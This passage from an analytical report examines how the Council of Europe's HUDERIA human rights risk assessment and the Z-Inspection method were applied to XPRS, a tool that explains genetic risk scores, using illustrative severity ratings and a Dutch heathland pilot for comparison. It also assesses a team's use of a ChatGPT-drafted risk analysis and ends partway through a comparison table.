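To answer the first question for XPRS, a hospital has to decide whether to use a genetic score and, if so, whether to explain it with XPRS. The Korean study found that the score gave only a modest gain over the usual risk factors, so a clinic could get most of the predictive value from an ordinary examination, a few questions and a blood test, without storing anyone's genome. There is no comparable evidence about the explanation.

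The first question also concerns marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what is already there. If a hospital already holds its patients' genomes, running XPRS adds fairly little risk, although a breakdown by gene reveals more than a single total. If a second hospital would have to collect genomes to run XPRS, the marginal risk includes everything that could go wrong with a new genetic database, so the same software could fail the assessment there even if it passed at the first hospital.

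Triage tests whether the benefits outweigh the risks and, separately, whether the use is compatible with human rights. A system can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a hospital secretly ran XPRS on stored blood samples and found thousands of people at high risk, many of whom then got useful treatment. By some counts, the benefits would outweigh the harm, but the secret testing would still be very hard to reconcile with the patients' right to privacy, however many treatments succeeded. A team that treats the zero questions only as a cost-benefit exercise would miss the privacy problem.

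### Five steps for involving the people affected

The second element, stakeholder engagement, has five steps. In the first, stakeholder analysis, the team identifies whom the system may affect and who can influence it. The Council of Europe recommends considering the views of people who are disproportionately at risk, particularly vulnerable to harm, or least able to influence the design. For XPRS, these might be patients who depend on private insurance, patients who find statistics hard to follow, and siblings who have never visited the clinic.

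The second step is called positionality reflection. The assessors consider how their own education, work, income and institution affect what they notice. For example, a team of geneticists and doctors with secure jobs and good health cover may easily underestimate how serious it is to lose insurance.

In the third step, the team sets objectives, which affect how the engagement should be run. For example, interviews meant to discover unknown harms should be open-ended, while participants in a workshop on a proposed consent form need to see the form. In the fourth step, the team chooses a method that people can take part in, given the available time and money and obstacles such as poor internet access. The criteria for this step include giving participants information they can understand, publishing the findings where appropriate, and making a named person or unit responsible for follow-up.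 In the fifth step, the team carries out the engagement and documents it.

The level of participation can vary widely. The Alan Turing Institute's *Stakeholder Engagement Process* describes a range from a project team analysing its stakeholders without speaking to them, to community-led participation and co-design from the earliest stages. The institute, the UK's national centre for data science and AI, also drafted the original proposal for HUDERIA. HUDERIA leaves open whether to carry out the engagement element at all.

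Such flexibility is hard to reconcile with ECNL's view that nobody can properly identify the impacts without the people affected. Proportionality is a reasonable defence, since patients have limited time and would not want a hospital to consult them about every minor program. But the team decides how much to consult on the basis of COBRA, which it may have completed before hearing from anyone outside. If so, a harm that only patients would have raised can't increase the risk rating, and so can't trigger the consultation that would reveal it. A few early interviews with patients would reduce this problem and take little effort. HUDERIA allows for them because teams can change the order of its elements.

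Governments discussing draft guidance on engagement in April 2026 noticed another gap. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), they asked for more attention to people a system could affect indirectly, and for feedback from stakeholders at every stage. The first request matters a great deal in genetics, because a test also concerns the patient's relatives, who may not be on any of the clinic's patient lists.

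### Rating one harm: an insurer obtains genetic risk scores

The third element is the risk and impact assessment. The team works out how each harm could occur and then rates its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The first three together make up severity.

An insurer could obtain patients' genetic risk scores in several ways. A hospital might share data with the insurer under a contract, a contractor might sell a file, hackers might steal one, or the insurer might require applicants to hand over their results. Someone could also link supposedly anonymous genetic data to named people. Each route needs a different safeguard, since encryption, for example, does not protect a patient who has to hand over the score to get insurance.

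The team should also specify what the insurer does with the scores. The Council of Europe's examples of large systems include one that a health insurer uses to flag "at-risk" patients for early intervention programmes. An insurer could use the same information to offer someone help or to refuse them cover.

Suppose a hospital has run XPRS on 10,000 patients. A contractor passes the scores of 200 of them to a private insurer, which raises their premiums or refuses to insure them. HUDERIA has no numerical scale, so the ratings below use an invented one from 1 (least serious) to 4 (most serious).

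| Variable | Definition | The insurer case | Invented rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm is | People may lose cover for medical costs | 4 |
| Scope | How many people it affects and for how long | 200 patients and possibly their relatives, perhaps for life | 2 |
| Reversibility | How far people can return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one | The insurer can restore cover, but the patients can't make their genetic information secret again | 4 (hard to reverse) |
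| Probability | How likely the harm is | A contractor has to break the rules and an insurer has to go along with it | 1 |

To judge scale, the team considers who would suffer most. A wealthy patient may be able to pay for treatment without insurance, while a poorer patient who is already ill may have to go without. In the Korean study, about two-thirds of the people in the top tenth of scores did not have diabetes at the start, so an insurer that mistook a high score for a diagnosis would penalise many people without the disease.

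Scope includes the proportion of a group that the system harms, which the Council of Europe calls the level of exposure. The 200 patients make up 2% of the hospital's 10,000. But if they all came from a clinic for low-paid workers with only 250 patients, exposure in that group would be 80%, which a team looking only at the hospital-wide figure would miss.

The definition of scope is slightly inconsistent. In the COBRA element, scope includes the vulnerability of the people affected. In the later assessment element, scope means numbers and duration, and questions about vulnerability appear under both scale and scope. A team that raises both the scale and scope ratings because the patients are poor may count the same fact twice. It could avoid this by using scale for how severely the harm would affect vulnerable people and scope for how many of them it would affect.

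How reversible a harm is depends on the people affected as well as on the harm itself. A patient can't replace a genome the way a bank can replace a stolen card within days. A court could order the insurer to delete the scores and restore the policies, which would repair much of the financial damage, but a patient without savings or legal help might find that process far harder than a lawyer would.

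Probability is separate from severity. A legal ban on insurers using genetic data makes the harm less likely but no less serious if it happens. The team can estimate probability from data, expert judgement or both. For a prototype that no clinic uses yet, it would have to rely mostly on judgement, so the probability rating of 1 is the least certain of the four.

### How the ranking rule changes the order

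A team with limited resources may have to decide which harms to deal with first. The Council of Europe prescribes no formula for combining the four variables, so the team may use a calculation, a matrix, a set of rules or a qualitative judgement. For human rights, it may consider both grave effects on a few people and slight effects on many.

Comparing the insurer case with a milder harm shows why the choice matters. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 patients see a tall column of dots on an XPRS plot, think it means they are ill, and worry until a doctor corrects them at their next appointment. The ratings are again invented.

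| Harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability | Product of all four | Gravest severity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer obtains scores | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 32 | 4 |
| Patients worry needlessly | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 48 | 3 |

The order of the two harms depends on how the team combines their ratings. If it multiplies them, needless worry ranks first, with 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 48 against 4 × 2 × 4 × 1 = 32 for the harm involving the insurer. If it ranks each harm by the highest of its three severity ratings and uses probability only to break ties, the harm involving the insurer ranks first, with 4 against 3.

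Multiplying the ratings treats them as quantities, although nobody has shown that a harm rated 4 is twice as bad as one rated 2. The product is also very sensitive to guesses. If the team raised the insurer's probability from 1 to 2, the product would double to 64 and the order would reverse, so the ranking depends on the rating the team knows least about.

Ranking by the gravest rating better fits the idea that rights belong to individuals, because a patient who loses health cover is no better off because the other harm is mild. But this rule can also misrank harms. If 9,000 patients worried instead of 3,000, the team might raise the scope rating of that harm to 4. The two harms would then tie, and the tie-break would put needless worry first, even though each patient's worry was as mild as before. Ranking by scale first would avoid that result, but it would give less weight to harms that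 build up across a population.

No rule is best for every case, but a team can choose one before it rates anything, which makes it harder to pick a rule because it gives a convenient answer. The team should also publish the separate ratings beside the final ranking. In this example, it might not need to choose between the harms, since it can afford both a clearer caption on the plot and tighter control of the contractor's access.

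### From avoiding the harm to compensating for it

The fourth element is the mitigation plan, in which the team decides what to do about each harm. The team first looks for connections between harms. If patients hear that insurers might see their scores, some may refuse a test that would have helped them, so a privacy risk becomes a health risk as well. Legal obligations limit the team's discretion. A hospital can't leave out a safeguard that data protection law requires, even if the team ranked the harm low.

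The Council of Europe suggests a mitigation hierarchy with four levels, from most to least preferred:

1. **Avoid** means changing the system or the way people build and use it so that the harm does not arise. The hospital could calculate the score during the appointment, show it to the patient and keep no copy, which would leave the contractor nothing to sell.
2. **Mitigate** means making the harm smaller or less likely. If the hospital needs to keep the scores, it could restrict access, log every look at a file and store names separately.
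3. **Restore** means returning people to their earlier situation or an equivalent one. The insurer could delete the scores and reinstate the policies on the old terms.
4. **Compensate** means making up for the harm in money or in some other way when the other options are neither possible nor effective. The hospital or the insurer could pay for treatment that a patient had to fund without cover.

Before a system is in use, only the first two levels apply, because nobody has suffered the harm yet. Once it is in use, several levels may be necessary at once. For example, after a leak, the hospital would have to cut off the contractor's access while it helped the 200 patients get their policies back. The order of preference rules out a plan in which a company lets a foreseeable harm happen because paying the victims would be cheaper than redesigning the product.

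Avoiding one harm can also make patients' health worse. If the hospital keeps no scores, a doctor can't compare this year's result with last year's or contact patients when researchers improve the score. The team can return to the zero questions now that it knows what the safeguards would involve. If the only convincing protection against insurers were to collect no genetic data, the hospital would have a good reason to go back to the usual risk factors.

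The plan should state who is responsible for each measure and, where appropriate, include a plain explanation of the remedies people have. National and international law determine which legal remedies exist, and HUDERIA does not create a new court or complaints body. The Council of Europe advises organisations to apply existing accountability mechanisms to AI and to give people information they can use to exercise their rights.

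The insurer case shows why patients need information first. A patient refused cover by letter cannot know that a genetic score played a part, or that it came from the hospital. A right to compensation is of little use to people who don't know they have grounds to complain. The hospital would need an access log to discover the leak and a duty to tell the patients, who would need a contact with the authority to act.

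The team then plans how to review the assessment until the system is retired. A review may be needed if the organisation changes the system, for example by giving XPRS a new set of effect sizes or linking it to the hospital's main patient records. It may also be needed if outside circumstances change, such as insurance law or the population the clinic serves. Again there are no fixed intervals or triggers, so the team has to set its own. For instance, if the hospital signed a data-sharing agreement with an insurer, the probability rating of 1 would immediately be out of date.

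### Legal status, missing parts and training

HUDERIA is non-binding guidance, as the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) states. The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the methodology on 28 November 2024. It adopted the COBRA resources, which contain the lists of risk factors and areas of concern, on 5 November 2025, which the Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025) records as the last day of the committee's final plenary meeting. The resources are lettered A, B, C, E and F. The committee considered a Resource D and left it out, but did not rule out adding it later.

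The documents differ on whether the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, approved the resources. The April 2026 edition gives 25 February 2026 as the date of approval, and a news item, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), also uses the word "approved". But in the decision itself, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), the ministers' deputies only "took note of" the resources, which normally means acknowledging a document without endorsing its content. The difference matters to anyone who wants to cite the ministers' backing, although even formal approval would not have made the resources binding.

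HUDERIA's relationship with the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a Council of Europe treaty that binds its parties, is also easy to misread. The preface to the COBRA resources states that HUDERIA is not "a means for implementing the Framework Convention". Yet the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which is now responsible for HUDERIA, calls the HUDERIA Model its "principal operational instrument" for giving effect to the treaty (Council of Europe, 2026).

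The two descriptions are compatible because HUDERIA may help a state meet its treaty obligations without proving that it has met them. The state has to meet the treaty's own requirements on risk management whichever method it uses. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe, but this did not make HUDERIA compulsory for European hospitals. A completed HUDERIA assessment also does not automatically satisfy Article 27 of the EU AI Act. The Council of Europe does not present the COBRA resources as best practice or a minimum standard, so a company that advertises its product as "HUDERIA-compliant" is claiming a status that does not exist.

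The April 2026 edition did not yet include the detailed resources for stakeholder engagement or the guidance on roles and responsibilities. Council of Europe terms of reference gave CDNET until 31 December 2026 to complete both, and the Council of Europe reports that CDNET adopted them at its meeting of 21–23 October. The XPRS assessment appeared in April, so it could not use them.

Other parts are unfinished. According to the Council of Europe's draft report, CDNET set up working groups in April 2026 on guidelines for buying AI systems and on how HUDERIA fits with other frameworks. It postponed work on templates and workflows, and welcomed a proposal for an online tool. Practitioners had discussed workflows, documentation and grievance mechanisms two months earlier, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026).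 Until there are common templates, hospitals may record their assessments in ways that are hard to compare. CDNET's next plenary is on 6–8 April 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET*.

The Council of Europe has been training people to use the method at HUDERIA Academies. According to its *HUDERIA Academy*, participants spend two days applying the method's stages to a model case that is relevant to them but too generic to identify with any country. The academy for health took place in Paris on 21–23 September 2026, in cooperation with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The Council of Europe counted 30 participants, including policymakers and health professionals.

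The first academy for local and regional authorities followed on 17–19 November, with participants from 18 European countries. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Local Authorities*, one aim was to test the method on an AI system relevant to local government and learn how to adapt it. An exercise like this can show whether officials understand the questions and where they get stuck. But a model case has no patients, so it can't show whether hospitals that follow the method protect patients any better than those that don't.

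## How the two assessments have been run together

An organisation can do the human rights assessment first and the trustworthy AI assessment afterwards, embed one in the other so that the same team does both, or merge them into a single new instrument. The choice affects what the assessors know when they judge a risk and how much of each method they use.

### Rights first

The EU expert group recommends that "a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) should be performed" before an organisation assesses its own system with ALTAI, according to Insight Centre's *Fundamental Rights*, a page of the list's online version. ALTAI is voluntary and doesn't require the FRIA, so an owner can skip the FRIA and still complete the questionnaire.

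The same page suggests four main questions, which cover discrimination, the rights of the child, privacy, and freedom of expression and assembly. The discrimination question is directly relevant to XPRS because its grounds include genetic features. Most of the follow-up questions are about whether the owner has processes to monitor and correct a problem, much like ALTAI's own questions. None is about how severe a harm would be or how many people it would affect, so answering only these questions would be a much less thorough assessment than the one HUDERIA describes.

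Starting with the human rights assessment can save work. If a hospital finds that it can't keep genetic scores away from insurers, it may drop the project before anyone spends weeks on the seven requirements. But the rights assessors then lack the technical evidence that the trustworthy AI assessment produces, so they may have to guess what the system can reveal about a person and return to the question later.

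### One instrument for both

In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*, De Santis and Esposito combine a FRIA with ISO/IEC 42005, a voluntary international standard for assessing the impact of AI systems. They divide each into five requirements and give every requirement a measurable indicator. For human oversight, the indicator is the median time between a recommendation appearing on a doctor's screen and the doctor's recorded response. For contestability, or people's ability to challenge a result, it is the share of recommendations that come with a sufficiently complete explanation.

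De Santis and Esposito tried the combined assessment on a clinical decision-support system for patients with chronic conditions, partly under simulated stress. When the workload was high, doctors took longer to respond than the acceptable limit, and explanations were incomplete for unusual recommendations. They give no figures when discussing these results. It is also unclear whether patients took part, because they say the consultation had no way to include patients but later report what patients asked for.

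Indicators like these make it easier to check whether a safeguard works, but they can measure the wrong thing. For example, a doctor who clicks "accept" without looking would do well on response time. XPRS would probably get close to 100% on explanations because it breaks down every score it processes, but nobody knows whether doctors or patients understand the plots.

The papers also differ on which standard covers an AI management system, meaning an organisation's standing policies and roles for AI. De Santis and Esposito treat it as a requirement of ISO/IEC 42005, while *HH4AI* (Ceravolo, Damiani and colleagues, 2025) places it in ISO/IEC 42001. A hospital should check the clause numbers in De Santis and Esposito's tables before relying on them.

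HH4AI is a method for FRIAs that draws on such standards. The system's owner describes it and answers a human rights checklist, which leaves out questions that don't fit the system's stage or field of use. The owner then studies in detail only the impacts that the checklist flags. This saves effort, but one wrong answer can keep a serious harm from being examined. Ceravolo and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional health triage service, so their example can't show how often this would happen. The problem extends beyond HH4AI, since *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) finds that proposed models for assessing AI risks tend to rely on checklists.

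A merged instrument would also combine work that organisations often divide between departments. In *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), an interview study, one privacy professional worried that assessing fundamental rights could mean "invading some other team's scope". Participants were also concerned that risks to human rights are hard to measure, and a merged instrument would have to measure them.

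### The Dutch government's instrument

The Dutch province of Fryslân embedded a rights assessment in a trustworthy AI assessment three years before the XPRS team did. *Lessons Learned in Performing a Trustworthy AI and Fundamental Rights Assessment* (Boonstra, Bruneault and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilot, which ran from May 2022 to January 2023. It combined Z-Inspection with the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which the Dutch government recommends to public authorities.

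Utrecht University developed FRAIA for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021 (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024, *FRAIA in action*). Government organisations can use it when they consider developing, buying or using an algorithm, or to evaluate one they already use. The last of its four parts is a fundamental rights assessment with a seven-step roadmap, and an annex lists the rights in four groups (rights of the person, freedoms, equality and procedural rights). The Fryslân team did not follow the whole roadmap.

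| Step | Question | What the Fryslân team did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fundamental right | Does the algorithm affect a fundamental right, or threaten to? | Used the questions and added rights that the system might promote |
| 2. Specific legislation | Does a specific law apply to this right? | Left this to the wider Z-Inspection process |
| 3. Seriousness | How serious is the infringement? | Used the questions but dropped the four-level scale |
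| 4. Objectives | What is the algorithm meant to achieve? | Left this to the wider process |
| 5. Suitability | Is this algorithm a suitable way to achieve it? | Left this to the wider process |
| 6. Necessity | Is it necessary, or would other measures do? | Left this to the wider process |
| 7. Proportionality | Are the objectives important enough to justify the effect on rights? | Left this to the wider process |

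Other Dutch government bodies later tried FRAIA on 15 algorithms between autumn 2023 and spring 2024. The Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA in action* (2024) reports that participants were "always positively surprised" by the process and its outcome. PONT Data&Privacy's summary of the same pilots, *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)*, also mentions some scepticism, the time the assessments took and a need for clearer aims. The lessons in *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* come from facilitators of these 15 assessments, who know FRAIA well but are not neutral judges of it.

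### Fryslân's heathland model

Fryslân must by law monitor biodiversity in its nature areas, but ecologists survey the heathland by hand only once every ten to twelve years. The province commissioned a company to build a model that uses satellite images to map two grasses whose spread over heather is partly caused by nitrogen pollution. The model was a prototype at technology readiness level 6, about as mature as XPRS.

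At a kick-off meeting, the participants learned about the system and decided what expertise they needed. The assessment team then trained in the EU guidelines and Z-Inspection, received an introduction to FRAIA, and agreed on the scope. It split into three groups, one for technology, one for ecology, and one for ethics and fundamental rights. The groups worked in parallel, shared their results at regular meetings and mapped their findings to the EU guidelines.

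For each right that the system might affect, the ethics group claimed that the system affects it, does not affect it, or might affect it, and gave an argument and evidence for the claim. The group then used the EU guidelines to look for wider ethical issues. It drew on human rights law and court cases but did not assess whether the province was complying with the law.

Doing both assessments together helped, for example, with privacy. Satellite images can reveal details of people's property and how they use it. The technical group found that each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres, which is too coarse to identify anyone, and the ethics group concluded from this that the system did not affect the right to data protection. If the rights assessment had come first, this question would have stayed open until someone checked the resolution.

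The right to a healthy environment was harder to judge because whether the system would help or harm it depended on the system's accuracy. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled, based on the rights to life and to private and family life, that the government must cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25%. The ethics group took this ruling as evidence that the state must actively protect the environment. Good maps could help the province do so, while maps that missed the grasses could lead to too little protection.

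The technical group found weaknesses in the model and in how its accuracy was measured. The model assigns each pixel to one of six levels of grass cover, but the developers counted a prediction as correct whenever it fell on the same side of 50% as an ecologist's estimate. By that measure, a prediction of 0% is correct even if the ecologist recorded 20–40%. Ecologists who checked the maps found few errors that large, and the model almost always recognised areas that were clearly overgrown or clearly healthy, but its estimates for areas in between were hard to trust. Domain experts also pointed out that the grasses spread for reasons other than nitrogen, so even a perfect map of grass cover would not reliably show where nitrogen pollution is.

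The ethics group also considered the right to good administration, which includes a person's right to know the reasons for an official decision. The system could affect this right if officials used maps they could not explain to decide on a farmer's permit. The group recommended against using the system for decisions about individuals while it had these limitations.

The province acted on several of the technical recommendations. It wrote a model card, which describes how the model works and how well, defined clear performance metrics, and tested the model on places and years outside its training data. Policymakers were not using the system when Boonstra and colleagues wrote their report, partly because of the concerns the assessment had raised.

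The team drew nine lessons from the pilot. Some are practical, such as setting clear limits on what to assess and allowing time to develop a common language. Scientists and policymakers used different jargon, and some participants were not used to discussing law and ethics in English. Another lesson was that FRAIA and Z-Inspection strengthen each other. FRAIA provides a detailed list of rights but gives little guidance on how to run an assessment, such as how to avoid conflicts of interest or whom to share the results with, which Z-Inspection covers. Using both took a lot of time, however. The province suggested a full Z-Inspection for complex, high-risk systems and thought FRAIA alone, or the two combined, could be enough for others.

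A disadvantage of embedding is that the team may use only a small part of the embedded method. The Fryslân team found FRAIA's scale of seriousness too complex and replaced it with suggestions for reducing the risks. Its findings on rights also contain no separate answers on necessity and proportionality, where a rights assessment would compare the model with alternatives such as paying ecologists to survey the heath more often. This omission may matter little for a model that maps grass, but it would be serious for a tool that uses patients' genomes. The heathland model also processed no personal data, so the pilot provides little evidence on how the combination would work in a hospital.

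### The XPRS team

Five of the 24 people who wrote the Fryslân report also worked on the later XPRS assessment, so the later assessment builds on the earlier one and is not an independent test of the approach. The XPRS assessment began with meetings at Seoul National University in March 2025, followed by an online kick-off on 29 April. Seunggeun Lee, who created XPRS with Na Yeon Kim, presented the tool to the team on 13 May and answered questions. Vadim Pak of the Council of Europe joined on 17 May.

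The team formed three working groups, and Roberto Zicari of the Z-Inspection initiative coordinated the project.

| Group | Members | Backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics, law and human rights | Elisabeth Hildt and Emilie Wiinblad Mathez (co-leads), Ralf Beuthan, Heejin Kim, Sira Maliphol, Vadim Pak, Stephan Sonnenberg | Ethics, philosophy, law, human rights, and technology and society; one Council of Europe official |
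| Health care | Megan Coffee and Pedro Kringen (co-leads), Na Yeon Kim, Haekyung Lee, Seunggeun Lee | Two members of medical departments, one member of a trustworthy AI lab, the two creators of XPRS |
| AI technology | Jesmin Jahan Tithi and Magnus Westerlund (co-leads) | One researcher from Intel, one from a university lab for trustworthy AI |

No group included a patient or a patient representative. The technology group had two members and the ethics group had seven, so the team is more likely to have missed a technical problem than a legal one.

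The team collected information about XPRS under eleven headings, such as who the system affects, what worries them, what clinical studies exist and who owns the intellectual property. Each group analysed the scenarios separately to limit the groups' influence on one another, then sent a preliminary report to the whole team for comments. The groups then revised their reports and mapped the issues to the seven requirements.

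The rights assessment took place within the ethics group, in four steps:

1. The members discussed ethical risks and concerns openly.
2. They had ChatGPT draft a COBRA analysis, using the COBRA resources, which the Council of Europe had not yet published.
3. Small groups compared the draft with HUDERIA and with the concerns from the open discussion, and picked out the most relevant points.
4. The full group discussed and validated those points.

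It was sensible to hold the discussion before anyone read the draft, because people who start from a long, well-organised document may stop looking for problems that it leaves out. The members also had their own list already, so they could see what ChatGPT added to it.

### What the ChatGPT draft contributed

Beuthan and colleagues had ChatGPT write a draft as an experiment, partly because they had little time and few experts available. The draft covered all three COBRA contexts in short statements and bullet points. It helped the members quickly learn what the method requires, gave their analysis a structure, and raised considerations that had not come up in their discussions.

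But the draft needed heavy correction because it contained errors and some entries were too general or not clearly relevant to XPRS. The review was also harder than usual because no member "could explain the input or had ownership over it". Normally, if a lawyer writes that a tool threatens a right, a colleague can ask what she meant, and she can defend or withdraw the claim. Here the members had to work out what a statement might mean before they could decide whether it was true.

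Some of the published findings are still quite general. The entry on the scale of deployment, for example, is "National or multinational scale", with a note that the system could affect millions of people. This would be true of almost any screening tool, and XPRS is a prototype that no clinic uses. A hospital planning a pilot with 200 patients would learn little from this entry.

Beuthan and colleagues do not say how many errors they found, which points came only from ChatGPT, or how much time the draft saved after they had corrected it, so readers cannot tell whether it was worth the trouble. Another team could find out with little extra work by recording where each point came from and how many hours the review took. For example, a team might delete 25 of a draft's 60 points, already have 30 of them, and adopt the other five. The draft was probably worth reading if one of those five is a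 serious harm that everyone had missed, but if all five are trivial, the team would have done better to spend the time talking to patients.

Newer models would probably make fewer errors than the one the group used, but they would not solve the problem of ownership, because a hospital that restricts or approves a tool based on an assessment must be able to explain its reasons to the people affected. A team could solve this by treating every AI-written statement as a claim, as the Fryslân team did with its own statements about rights. A named member would have to adopt each claim and support it with an argument and evidence, and the team would delete any claim nobody adopted.

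De Santis and Esposito propose a different kind of automation, in which software would collect evidence for an assessment from a system's logs. This evidence is easier to check, because an assessor can compare a doctor's reported response time with the log entry. There is no log for checking ChatGPT's claim that a tool could stigmatise children, so someone has to investigate whether that is likely.

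### How much of HUDERIA the team used

Beuthan and colleagues describe the project as piloting HUDERIA, but they report results only for its first element, and not for all of that.

| HUDERIA element | What Beuthan and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Context-based risk analysis (COBRA) | Risk factors in the application context and four areas of concern: physical and mental integrity and dignity, privacy, equality, and children |
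| Stakeholder engagement | A comparison with Z-Inspection and advice to include patient advocates and minorities, but no results from consulting them |
| Risk and impact assessment | A comparison with Z-Inspection, but no ratings of scale, scope, reversibility and probability for each harm |
| Mitigation plan | A comparison with Z-Inspection and general recommendations, but no plan that says who must do what |

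Even for COBRA, they publish a list of risk factors only for the application context, although ChatGPT's draft covered all three contexts. They also do not report a triage decision on how much further assessment XPRS needs.

HUDERIA permits partial use, so the team could stop there, and a full mitigation plan would have been premature for a prototype. But the project can't show whether the whole method works for health AI. The most important gap is the risk and impact assessment, because without severity ratings a developer can't tell whether to deal first with insurers obtaining scores or with patients misreading a plot. The Fryslân team had also dropped its scale of seriousness, so both teams identified the rights at stake but did not systematically rate how badly the system could harm them.

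This may be a coincidence, but a plausible reason is that Z-Inspection already has a way to describe problems and recommend solutions, so a team can complete its report without rating severity. A team that embeds a rights assessment in Z-Inspection could prevent this by deciding at the start which steps it must complete.

### Can people assess their own tool?

The health care group had to judge whether XPRS would help doctors and patients, which is the main claim made for the tool. Two of the group's five members had created XPRS, so they had an interest in a favourable answer. Even with the best intentions, people find it hard to notice when a plot they designed is confusing.

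Outside that group, Zicari belongs to the same graduate school as the tool's creators. So does Heejin Kim, a legal scholar in the ethics group, who also lists a research grant that the creators list. The paper discloses all of this, and none of it shows that anyone softened a finding. The health care group did criticise the tool's unclear clinical role, but outsiders can't know whether a group without the creators would have been more critical.

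Pak's membership of the ethics group raises a different concern. He works for the Council of Europe committees responsible for HUDERIA, so his interest was in the method rather than in XPRS. The group, which included a HUDERIA official and a co-lead from the Z-Inspection initiative, concluded that HUDERIA and Z-Inspection complement each other. This may well be right, but it would be more convincing if it came from people who had no part in either method.

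The case for including all of them is that this was co-design, which Beuthan and colleagues describe as collective creativity that involves users and other stakeholders throughout the design process. The aim is to improve the tool, and only its developers can change it. They also know things that outsiders can't easily find out. For example, an outside assessor can spot the doubtful formula for single variants in the XPRS paper, but the developers can quickly check whether the program uses it. Similarly, Pak could explain a method whose resources were still unpublished and tell his colleagues in Strasbourg where it caused difficulties.

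This is a good argument for having developers present, but not for letting them help decide the findings. The Fryslân team separated the two roles more clearly. The company that built the heathland model supplied technical information but took no part in the assessment or the recommendations, and the project's main owners had to declare that they had no conflicting ties to the company. Even so, the assessment was not fully independent. Provincial staff co-wrote the report, and members of Rijks ICT Gilde, the central government's group of IT specialists, sat in the working groups, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website. The report's opening pages quote Rijks ICT Gilde praising the pilot as "a best practice". The experts worked unpaid, which removed one financial motive but, as Boonstra and colleagues acknowledge, could lead to uneven contributions.

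The XPRS health care group partly separated its assessment from the development team. Its early meetings included the developers and covered the tool's purpose, design and assumptions. Later it held "assessment-only meetings" to agree on the issues. This is a sensible arrangement, but Beuthan and colleagues list both of the tool's creators as full members of the group and don't say whether the two attended the later meetings.

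Developers who take part can also change the tool during the assessment. Boonstra and colleagues warn that, with very early designs, each question from the assessors may lead the developers to revise the system, until nobody knows which version the findings apply to. They recommend limiting how long the assessment lasts and when the developers may make changes. For XPRS, the team could assess a fixed version, let the developers respond in writing, and publish the response next to the findings. The developers could then correct factual mistakes but not remove criticism.

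Both projects are self-assessments in that the owner took part. Z-Inspection allows self-assessments as well as independent audits. A research team improving a prototype can reasonably choose a self-assessment, but a hospital deciding whether to use XPRS on patients should not treat a self-assessment as an audit. It should ask people with no stake in the tool to check the findings that matter most for its decision.

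## What both assessments find and what only one finds

### How the steps compare

Beuthan and colleagues compare HUDERIA and Z-Inspection step by step. Each HUDERIA element has only a rough counterpart in Z-Inspection.

| HUDERIA element | Nearest part of Z-Inspection | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Context-based risk analysis (COBRA) | Socio-technical scenarios | COBRA ends with a decision on whether to continue, and a scenario only describes how people would use the system |
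| Stakeholder engagement | Interdisciplinary team and list of people with a stake | Experts can discuss patients without hearing from any |
| Risk and impact assessment | Free-text issues mapped to the seven requirements | Mapping sorts issues by topic and doesn't rate their severity |
| Mitigation plan | Recommendations | A plan also says who must do what and how to monitor it |

The weakest match is between stakeholder engagement and the interdisciplinary team. A philosopher, a kidney specialist and a computer scientist know different things about XPRS, but all three could be wrong about what patients fear. The word "stakeholder" also has a different meaning in each method. Beuthan and colleagues reserve it for those who directly own the system's development and deployment, while in HUDERIA it includes anyone the system may affect. A team that says it consulted the stakeholders could therefore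 mean the developers or the patients. Z-Inspection's template for scenarios includes a question about whom the system influences, directly or indirectly, but a team can answer it without consulting those people. Beuthan and colleagues accept that HUDERIA is more rigorous on this point.

COBRA and the scenarios are closer, since both look at how people would use the system in practice. Beuthan and colleagues write that COBRA's three contexts "loosely correspond" to their working groups: application to ethics and law, design and development to technology, and deployment to health care. The match works for some questions but not others. Whether doctors have enough training is a deployment question in COBRA, and a health care group is well placed to answer it. Privacy during use is also a deployment question, but the ethics group handled it. Bias comes up in all three contexts, as past discrimination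 in the sector, as unrepresentative data, and as a result of how a hospital uses the system. If each group took only one context, someone would have to combine their findings on bias afterwards.

HUDERIA's last two elements, apart from their severity ratings, resemble how a Z-Inspection team describes issues, maps them and suggests solutions. The Z-Inspection team also records tensions, for which HUDERIA has no separate step. For example, the health care group noted that fuller explanations make the XPRS screen more complex and harder to use in a short consultation. A list of possible harms could easily omit this conflict, because a full explanation and a simple screen are both desirable.

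### The XPRS findings side by side

The three working groups listed 21 issues: six from health care, five from technology and ten from ethics. The rights analysis added four areas of concern and two rights that XPRS could promote, the right to health and the right to benefit from science. Beuthan and colleagues mapped 20 of the 21 issues to the seven requirements but did not map the rights findings.

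The table combines their findings with an interpretation of which right and which requirement each finding concerns most. The first eight rows are the areas the Council of Europe lists for public healthcare, and the last two are other areas that matter for XPRS. Many issues would fit in several cells.

| Area of concern | Human agency and oversight | Robustness and safety | Privacy and data governance | Transparency | Diversity and fairness | Societal and environmental well-being | Accountability |
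|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and mental integrity, dignity | Over-reliance on the score | Alarming results that prove wrong | Right not to know | When to tell a patient | – | – | Who answers for an ignored warning |
| Liberty, security, movement | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Privacy and data protection | – | Attacks on genetic data | Amount, storage and reuse of data | How much of their genome patients learn about | Consent to DNA collection | – | – |
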